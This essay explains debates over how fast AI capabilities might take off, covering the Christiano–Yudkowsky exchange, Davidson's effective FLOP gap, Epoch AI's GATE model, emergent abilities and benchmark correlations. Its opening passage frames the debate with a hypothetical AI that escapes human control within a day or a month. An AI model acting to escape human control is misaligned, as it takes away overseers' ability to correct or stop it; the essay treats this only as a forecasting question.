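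In response, Christiano judges earlier systems by what they can do, not by how many ideas they share with the final one. He argues that years before any AI could escape human control in a day, another could have done it in a month, and that one would have escaped first. In the reactor example, the multiplication factor also rose smoothly, and people who measured it as they built could see the threshold approaching. With AI, nobody knows where the threshold is or even which quantity to measure, so a smooth rise may give little practical warning.

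Much of the remaining disagreement is about investment. Christiano expects that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will have put so much money into every promising approach that none of them can leap far ahead. Yudkowsky answers that inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. The Wright brothers worked outside the main areas of transport spending, and the first atomic bomb was a departure from most military research. He allows that AI might be an exception, with the decisive system coming from heavily funded work. If that system descends from today's large models, Christiano's premise looks fairly strong, because companies are investing heavily in these models.

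### What each side predicted

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 were caught off guard by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. He admitted that he had been wrong too, because events from 2015 to 2020 went further toward his side of the argument than he had expected. Christiano thought that whatever Yudkowsky's views implied about those years was more wrong than right. In the debate, neither man cited a forecast of GPT-3 made before its release, so its success can't settle much between them.

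In September 2021, before GPT-4's release in 2023, Christiano and Yudkowsky made predictions about Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve slightly, with income starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in its capability, but said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and most programmers adopted it. Christiano was right that coding tools would improve release by release, but he underestimated how fast the business would grow. His figures imply at most about $320 million a year after five doublings, and the business is now many times larger.

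They also differed over the scale of the industry. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment, largely in the hope of future profit, and probably trillions in revenue, before AI became powerful enough to end the world. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy. The investment boom since then is closer to what Christiano expected, although AI companies' revenue is still well short of trillions. But Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the high prices Nvidia charged for its chips, and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia's dominance grew instead, which is some evidence that a leader can keep an advantage even when rivals have strong incentives to catch up.

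Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on bets because Yudkowsky's view rules out so little in advance. Christiano complained that it predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, AI was a big deal but not yet fully general. He could imagine self-driving cars, a far better Codex and AI companions earning $100 billion a year. Soares similarly writes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, and he calls this property of his view inconvenient.

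Useful general models that improve in public view are therefore more likely if Christiano is right, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's view. Suppose someone finds the two views equally plausible, and thinks such models had an 80% chance of appearing if Christiano is right and a 40% chance if Yudkowsky is. After seeing the models, that person should favour Christiano's view by two to one. The same evidence should count more heavily against the view that AI would do almost nothing useful until it became general.

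### A jump that comes from a later kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the jump will come from a different kind of system. He argues that language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, whereas the brain has a fairly simple core method for figuring things out that researchers haven't yet reproduced. Once a system built on such a method does anything impressive that language models can't, he guesses that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. On his view, steady progress in pretraining is almost no evidence of how abrupt takeoff will be.

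In the comments on *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, one participant argued that if capabilities keep scaling fairly smoothly, developers gain experience with each generation and never have to take too large a step, though he made an exception for AI that improves itself without human involvement. Someone replied that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet, but admitted that this reading was uncharitable. A long record of smooth scaling is good evidence about larger versions of the same design but much weaker evidence about a new design.

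Gradualists reply to Byrnes that a new method will also have a worse version first. Researchers would probably get it working on an enormous cluster long before it became efficient, and would combine it with language models as soon as that helped, so its gains would partly blend into the existing trend. Evolution also built the brain through many small changes, each useful or at least harmless at the time, which suggests that a partial copy would already do something. But engineers may add the pieces in a different order, so a partial copy might do nothing, just as a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until the last part is in place.

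## How wide the compute window is

Whether AI passes through the human range in months or decades depends on how far apart the human-level thresholds of different tasks lie. A simple model makes this easier to reason about. Give every cognitive task a number θ, the base-10 logarithm of its human-level threshold. If θ is 28 for drafting a routine lease, a training run of 10^28 effective FLOP is just large enough. Let x be the logarithm of the largest run so far. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

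F(x) = combined weight of all tasks with θ ≤ x

Statisticians call F the *cumulative distribution* of the thresholds. It rises steeply where many thresholds lie close together and slowly where they lie far apart. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year (the earlier formula for the band of human ability called this rate r), AI crosses a window W orders of magnitude wide in

T = W ÷ g years

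Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a log scale between 10^28 and 10^32, AI takes on another quarter of all tasks each year for four years. If they all lie between 10^28 and 10^28.5, AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing all of them in six months. Compute grows equally smoothly in both cases, and the second crossing is abrupt only because W is small compared with a year's growth.

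The public sees the models that developers release, so the jump in compute between releases matters too. If training compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, models released six months apart differ by 0.6. A window half an order of magnitude wide could fall entirely between two releases, while crossing a window four orders of magnitude wide would take about seven. Some jumps have been much larger. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more.

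Davidson's version of W, the *effective FLOP gap*, runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks by value to AI that can do all of them. He thinks starting at 5% would be too early, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and starting at 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Since the gap ends only when AI can do every task, its size is very sensitive to the hardest ones. It would be nearly six orders of magnitude of effective FLOP even if 95% of tasks became automatable within the first two and the rest were scattered over the next four.

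### Davidson's estimate

In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that AI that can do all cognitive work needs about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of it. Davidson treats anything from one to eight orders of magnitude as plausible and says the evidence informs this guess only weakly.

Davidson starts with an upper limit on the gap. His median estimate is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and he thought that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27, would not produce AI that could do 20% of tasks. The gap must then be less than nine orders of magnitude. But this limit depends heavily on the 10^36 figure, which rests mostly on comparisons with the human brain. If 10^31 FLOP were enough, the same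 reasoning would cap the gap at four orders of magnitude. The median gap in his simulations is only about 3.3 orders of magnitude, because the gap can't be wide if AI is easy to build.

### The spread between benchmarks

The most relevant evidence compares how much compute the same kind of model needs for different tasks. Davidson observes that larger versions of GPT-3 seemed likely to solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. The projections come from Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

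Finnveden took the published scores of eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, on 11 categories of benchmark. He rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0% and the best possible result as 100%. On a four-choice test, for example, 70% correct becomes 60%, because guessing would get 25% correct. He plotted these scores against the models' loss in predicting the next token, extended the curves, and used scaling laws to convert the loss into compute.

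Most categories improved at similar rates, which supports the idea that abilities rise together. The three main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote specifically to fool language models. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat and then climbed quickly, while even the full-sized GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on ANLI.

Finnveden attributes part of the similarity to selection, since researchers choose benchmarks that suit the models of the day. They learn little from a test that every model passes or every model fails completely, so they drop it. Nobody has filtered paid work this way, so its thresholds may be more spread out. Davidson also expects a wider gap for economic tasks than for benchmarks, but his reason is that economic tasks are much more varied. But a benchmark built from a model's failures may be harder for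 AI than anything a job requires, so four orders of magnitude is not a strict minimum.

The projections were also long extrapolations. Finnveden doubted that another hundredfold increase in compute would be enough to beat many of these benchmarks, and where a curve reaches the top depends on whether it stays straight or bends. Finnveden later added Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to the series. GPT-4's average was close to the trend, although OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. That gives some support to the average curve, but much less to the distance between the first and last benchmarks, which W depends on.

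### GPT-2, brains and long tasks

Davidson bases his next figure on his impression of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 after using both. He guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which gives a gap of about five. This is weak evidence because the gap depends almost entirely on the number of improvements he guesses. One would give 2.5 and three would give 7.5.

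Brain size suggests a narrower gap. In the data Davidson uses, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Repeating that increase 24 times makes the brain about ten times larger and adds 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much training data, so its training takes 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. If he counts only the computation a larger brain does over a lifetime of learning, the gap is one order of magnitude.

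He calls this extrapolation heroic. A gap of 120 points is eight standard deviations, far larger than the gap between almost any two workers. Language models also seem to improve more slowly than this. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about one human standard deviation, based partly on the exam scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that rate, eight standard deviations would take eight orders of magnitude instead of one or two. The Redwood figure is rough too, partly because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute.

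Long tasks could make the gap wider. A model learning to predict words gets feedback after every token, but a model learning to run a research project might not get feedback on a decision for months. Cotra calls this delay the *horizon length*, and her forecasting framework assumes that training compute rises in proportion to it. A month is more than 100,000 times as long as ten seconds, so if short-horizon training were enough for 20% of tasks but the rest required training on month-long horizons, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude. Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length is a coherent quantity. Developers may also be able to teach long tasks through shorter ones, as a trainee lawyer learns to run a case by first drafting letters and interviewing witnesses.

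The last piece of evidence is the difficulty of automating only part of a job. Suppose AI can check invoices but can't phone a supplier about an error. The firm has to redesign the clerk's work before it can use the AI, and may wait until the AI can make the calls too. AI would then need to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it could readily do 20% of tasks, which narrows the gap. Davidson gives no number for this effect. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of his report, objects that a delay in deployment may produce different dynamics from a narrower gap, and recommends modelling the delay separately.

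### Combining the estimates

Davidson settles on four because a gap below two seems inconsistent with how models have improved, and one much above five seems inconsistent with the evidence on brains. The reviewer challenges this way of combining the figures because they regard the benchmark and IQ results as minimums. If two towns are at least two miles apart by one measurement and at least four by another, they are at least four miles apart, not three.

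The reviewer also thinks that evidence from within one field is of little use for estimating W. Knowing how a program went from beginner to champion at Go doesn't help predict how much later AI will become a competent nurse. A better picture, adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is a landscape in which the height of each point is the difficulty of a task for AI and rising water is the growth of AI's abilities. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest useful ground, and it could be large. Davidson's report also found that reinforcement learning took more than four orders of magnitude more compute than training language models. The reviewer notes that adding this to the spread among language tasks could give a total of more than eight orders of magnitude.

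This picture also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. Scaled-up primate brains might overtake humans at most tasks at about the same scale because they are built so much like ours. AI is built differently and can be far better than people at one task while remaining worse at another, so its thresholds should be more spread out. The evidence makes a window of one or two orders of magnitude look unlikely for systems like today's, but it doesn't distinguish well between four orders of magnitude and eight.

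### From width to years

Effective compute in the largest run is the product of the efficiency of the algorithms, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add up. In his summary, Davidson projects that once investors recognise AI's potential, effective compute will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because developers will devote a rapidly rising share of the world's chips to a single run. When that share can rise no further, growth falls to about 0.4. The average in his central case is 0.5, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. It takes about five years in his full simulation, which also includes AI's own contribution to research.

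Recent growth has been more than twice as fast. The physical compute in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, and common estimates put algorithmic progress at about threefold. Together they give a factor of about 15 a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Some later estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, but with a wide margin of error. The twofold and twentyfold rows below illustrate how much such an error could matter.

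| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | W = 1 | W = 4 | W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's average | 0.5 | 2 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 2× | 1.0 | 12 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 1.2 | 10 months | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 1.5 | 8 months | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 20× | 2.0 | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |

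Uncertainty about W affects the time more than uncertainty about algorithms does. Moving from the twofold row to the twentyfold row halves the time, while moving from the narrowest window to the widest multiplies it by eight.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had, which fits the threefold estimate. Under the sixfold estimate, algorithms would contribute slightly more than compute, so either progress in algorithms has sped up or the two methods measure different things.

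The times for wide windows are probably too short, because nobody can make the largest training run five times bigger every year for long. After 3.4 years of that growth, the largest run would be about 240 times bigger. If the cost of computation halves every three years, a run that costs $500 million today would grow into one costing more than $50 billion after 3.4 years and nearly $6 trillion after 6.8 years. A window of eight would therefore take considerably longer than seven years unless algorithms improved much faster or AI had already made the world far richer.

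### How GATE turns compute into automated tasks

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses the same idea of a gap to predict how much work AI can automate. It starts with a fixed share of tasks already automated, f₀. That share stays constant until effective compute C reaches a starting level, C_start, and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale until C reaches C_full, where AI can do everything:

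f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C_start) ÷ (log C_full − log C_start)

By default, f₀ is 10% and C_full is 10^36.5, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest run at the start of 2025. The gap between C_start and C_full is 55% of that distance, or about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in effective compute within the gap automates another 15% of tasks. If the gap is measured from 20% of tasks, as Davidson measures it, it is about 5.3 orders of magnitude.

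*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson chooses the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolates between them. The code for his model also extends the curve below 20%. The table shows how far each level lies from the 20% point, in orders of magnitude:

| Share of tasks | Davidson | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.4 | already automated |
| 10% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
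| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Davidson's curve starts slowly and steepens, while GATE's is flat and then rises at a constant slope. Above 20% they have nearly the same shape. Neither shape is based on measurements of individual tasks, and *GATE* uses a straight line because it is easy to work with. If the thresholds for 70% of tasks fell within the same half order of magnitude, somewhere in the middle of the window, neither model would show the resulting jump.

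Davidson's interpolation also has the odd effect of lowering the compute requirement for the easiest tasks when the requirement for the hardest tasks rises. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than he thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. The gap between the two grows from four to seven orders of magnitude, and the code stretches the whole curve to fit. The 5% level moves from 1.4 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the 20% point, even though the new evidence concerned only the hardest tasks.

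### Whether one scale can order the tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the mix of training data strongly affects programming scores, so a model trained on more code may pass the programming threshold earlier and the medicine threshold later. The threshold model omits this effect because it assumes that a given amount of effective compute always produces the same abilities. Each threshold depends on the training method as well as the task, so W changes when developers change their methods.

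The gain from a better algorithm can also change with scale, rather than acting as a fixed multiplier on compute. The reviewer questions cite measurements of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and on the fitted curves it is equivalent to about ten times the compute at 10^24 FLOP and about 1,400 times at 10^36. An estimate of algorithmic progress from small runs could therefore be much too low for large ones, and AI might cross the window faster than the table suggests. The reviewer also expects that a new technique could bring a sudden advance that no efficiency multiplier captures, as step-by-step reasoning did.

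GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, yet it was more capable. If the only evidence that better methods gave it more effective compute is its higher scores, the claim that more effective compute produces more ability becomes true by definition. Measuring W therefore requires an estimate of effective compute that doesn't depend on the abilities it is supposed to predict.

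Part of GPT-5's improvement came from post-training and from *run-time compute*, the computation a model uses while answering. Both can lower a threshold without a larger pretraining run. *GATE* includes the effect of run-time compute. By default, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute, and developers can increase run-time compute by up to 100,000 times, which is equivalent to about 316 times more training compute. AI can therefore become able to do a task with 2.5 orders of magnitude less training compute, more than half the width of Davidson's central estimate, although automating the task may at first cost too much to be worthwhile.

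Extra run-time compute probably helps more with a mathematical proof, where the model can try many approaches and check each one, than with advice to a grieving family. Post-training is similarly uneven when it rewards answers that a computer can check. If these methods helped every task equally, all the thresholds would move together and W would stay the same. Because they help some tasks more than others, they can widen the window even as they speed up progress overall.

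### What progress since 2023 implies

In 2023, Davidson took the small size of the AI market as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Effective compute has since grown by about four orders of magnitude, at 1.2 a year, and AI still can't do all cognitive work. Going from 1% of cognitive tasks to all of them therefore probably takes an increase of more than four orders of magnitude. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument from simultaneous gains, in which one or two tenfold increases in effective compute would let AI do the work of nearly every profession.

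It is weaker evidence about the size of the effective FLOP gap, because nobody has established whether or when AI passed the 20% mark. If AI passed it at the beginning of 2025, effective compute has grown by about two orders of magnitude since then, and the gap must be wider than that. If AI has yet to reach 20%, the gap could still be as narrow as one order of magnitude. Sales figures can't settle this, since firms may be slow to use what AI can already do.

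Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Faster progress could mean that effective compute is growing faster than 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, in which case AI would cross the whole window sooner. Or it could mean that the new methods have lowered some thresholds, in which case AI may reach expert level in mathematics and programming early, while work that is harder to check takes nearly as long as before.

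## Smooth training loss and sudden gains on single tasks

AI could approach each threshold gradually or suddenly, however wide the compute window is. Training loss can fall smoothly from one generation of models to the next while scores on some task stay near zero and then rise sharply. Researchers call an ability that appears this way *emergent*, and since 2022 they have argued over whether the models change suddenly or only their scores do.

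### When every step has to succeed

As with the 100-step jobs described earlier, a single mistake can ruin a long task. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, its chance of completing the task is

success = p^n

With 20 steps, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from about 1% to about 36%:

| Chance of getting a step right | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
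|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A manager who sees only finished 20-step jobs would think the system had gone from useless to promising, while an engineer who counts correct steps would see steady progress. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. If the true success rate is 1.2%, a test of 50 jobs will more likely than not record no successes.

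### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) pointed out that developers could predict a larger model's loss but not its specific skills. The paper compared this to weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a season. Three-digit addition was one example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80% of the time.

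A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases from published results. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. The abilities that needed only ordinary prompting appeared in training runs of between about 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The highest figure was for Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and more compute.

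Wei and colleagues conceded that counting only exact answers as correct can hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved while scores stayed near chance. But they also saw abilities emerge on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, so the need to get many steps right couldn't fully explain the sudden gains.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the models. They tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems and found the familiar jump when they counted only fully correct answers, but a smooth curve when they counted the errors in the same answers. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

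Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability a model puts on each option. They also made the abilities of image models appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough metric.

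This explains part of the jump in the addition results. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right or wrong independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That rise is much less abrupt than the published curve, but the error rate per digit still fell from 57% to 7% between two models that differed about thirteenfold in size, so the underlying skill was improving fast.

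The formula also shows how much compute such a rise takes. If ℓ is the average loss per step, then p = e^(−ℓ) and

success = e^(−n·ℓ)

For success to rise from 10% to 90%, n·ℓ has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of 22, however long the task is. If ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the rise takes about 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute, or nearly four years at the recent growth rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If ℓ falls tenfold each time, as it roughly did for GPT-3's addition, the rise takes a little over a year. If ℓ follows a power law, a longer task has the same curve on a logarithmic scale of compute, shifted towards more compute, so models succeed at long tasks later than at short ones, but their success rates need not rise any faster. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes longer sequences as sharpening the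 jump.

### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the metric critique fully explained emergence, and later experiments have supported them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed that sets a model's starting weights, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not, and the division remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a jump.

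The same team took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy. When a tenth of the training data was multiple-choice questions, some copies learned to give valid answers and others still scored near zero. Every copy of a model three times larger learned to do so. A smooth average over many runs is of little help to a developer who can afford only one very large run.

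Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, linked sudden gains on single tasks to abrupt changes inside the models. They followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task such as continuing a repeated list of numbers, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then leapt between one saved copy of the model and the next. The leap came at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers transferred the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the leap, they recovered most of the ability. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about how often large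 models make such leaps at professional work.

### Whether anyone can predict the rise

An ability can rise steeply and still be predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, performance sometimes got worse with scale, sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes showed no clear trend, so not all of them were sudden breakthroughs. A task's pattern could also change with details such as the number of answer choices.

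Some of this unpredictability comes from the forecasting methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a formula based directly on training compute describes benchmark accuracy well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on records of earlier models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

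Forecasting is hardest for a task on which all the small models score zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) solved this by showing the models part of a worked solution, or letting a stronger model influence each token, and measuring how scores changed with the amount of help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast the unaided score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points. The forecast from a standard curve was off by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

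This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable by nature. But the largest model in the GSM8K forecast used only about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the hints, and developers often have neither for work that no AI can yet do.

Researchers can also look inside the model for early signs of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that, in experiments with simple artificial languages, the formation of one internal circuit predicted when an ability would appear, typically 975 training steps ahead. In a language designed to make this method fail, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs.

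### How sudden skills add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how sudden skills can produce a smooth loss curve. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called *quanta*, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th piece helping on a share of the text proportional to

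k^(−(α+1))

If each piece lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, a model that has learned the first n pieces has a loss of approximately

L(n) = a + B · n^(−α)

Here a is the loss of a model that has learned every piece, and B is a constant. The model learns each piece suddenly, but most pieces affect so little text that the total loss barely moves. With α = 0.4, the hundredth piece helps about 630 times less often than the first. Going from 100 pieces to 200 removes about 24% of the remaining reducible loss in a hundred small steps.

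To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks on 500 artificial problems, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each problem, the network had to work out whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The loss on any one problem stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

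The pattern is less clear in real language. In a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens in this larger group depend on many pieces at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

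If the theory is roughly right, a model should learn rare skills at widely separated scales. It needs to see a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, so a point of law that comes up once in 100 million tokens takes 100 times as much data as one that comes up once in a million. Developers can get the model to learn it sooner by adding legal text.

### When averaging works, and when it fails

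Averaging smooths sudden gains on single tasks in the same way. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, AI goes from 0% to 100% on each task in a single jump, and the jumps are scattered at random over four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Between two releases 0.6 orders of magnitude apart, the average score would rise by about 15 percentage points, give or take 4.

Epoch AI's compute-based framework relies on a 2023 study by Owen, which found that average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU rose smoothly with scale. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Epoch AI infers that average performance over all the tasks in the economy may also rise very smoothly.

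That inference fails if the jumps have a common cause. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gain on a single task between two releases, ρ the average correlation between gains on different tasks, and N the number of tasks. Then

variance of the average gain = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N]

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of just 0.2, the gain in the example becomes 15 points, give or take 16, and a thousand more tasks would hardly narrow that range. A missing skill that many jobs need, such as correcting one's own mistakes, could produce this correlation.

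MMLU may be an example of simultaneous gains. Wei and colleagues list its average over all 57 subjects as emergent, because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. If each subject had improved independently, the average should have risen above chance gradually.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores on 12 tests against their pretraining loss. Scores on eight tests improved smoothly from the beginning. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, GSM8K and its Chinese translation) stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold, so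 all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain it.

After the threshold, however, the scores climbed gradually, which helps reconcile the shared threshold with Owen's smooth averages. This is the second of the four combinations set out earlier, in which tasks cross together but gradually.

The shared cause might also be a more modest skill than general reasoning. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes *symbol binding*, the ability to match an answer to its letter. A model may be able to name the drug that treats an infection but fail to choose option C, where that drug is listed. Learning symbol binding would raise scores in medicine, law and history at once without adding any knowledge of those subjects. But this can't explain all of Du and colleagues' results, because GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, and scores improved smoothly on a reading test in much the same format as MMLU. Du and colleagues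 suspect that tasks with sudden gains differ in difficulty from those with smooth gains.

Experiments on artificial problems show that a shared cause can improve several abilities together, either suddenly or gradually. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), learning the general structure of an invented language led to simultaneous jumps on several measures. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models first learned to copy facts, and several other abilities then appeared together without a sharp transition.

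### All-or-nothing work and partial success

Epoch AI argues that emergence mostly affects narrow tasks with an exact answer, such as predicting the next number from a fixed algorithm, where a model has either learned the rule or not. It says that scientific reasoning, by contrast, has many levels between hopeless and perfect, and that most jobs depend on doing several things well. This is plausible, but it rests on a general description of work rather than on measurements.

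The same work can often either allow partial success or require every part to be right, depending on who checks it. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses, and a lawyer takes 30 minutes to write a clause, 10 minutes to check one that AI has drafted and 30 minutes to replace a bad one. Writing the whole contract without AI takes ten hours. If AI gets 80% of clauses right, the lawyer needs 5 hours 20 minutes, and at 95% the lawyer needs 3 hours 50 minutes. The benefit grows steadily, even though the share of drafts with no mistakes jumps from 1% to 36%. Research summaries, translations and first drafts of reports also allow partial success.

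Work is closer to all-or-nothing when nobody corrects it before it takes effect, as with a bank transfer, a drug dose or a court filing that one defect invalidates. One mistake can also make a computer program fail, but programmers can run automatic tests and try again. Even at a 1.2% success rate, 100 independent attempts would give about a 69% chance of at least one working program.

For the contract to go out unread and be free of mistakes 99% of the time, AI would have to get about 99.95% of clauses right. It already saved the lawyer nearly half the time with an error rate about 400 times higher. Unless errors fall very quickly, AI will be useful as an assistant long before it can replace the lawyer.

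## Whether abilities rise together from model to model

If gains on different tasks are closely correlated, sudden improvements on single tasks can add up to a sudden improvement overall. Researchers have measured something close to this correlation by giving many models the same benchmarks, and found that models that do well on one usually do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

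### How researchers find a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. These scores are invented:

| Model | Law | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The correlation is 0.98 between law and medicine, 0.84 between law and programming, and 0.71 between programming and medicine. The researcher rescales each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*. The weights are 0.61 for law, 0.54 for programming and 0.58 for medicine, so it is nearly a plain average, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from model C, which scores higher than B in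 law and medicine but lower in programming.

When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) ÷ K

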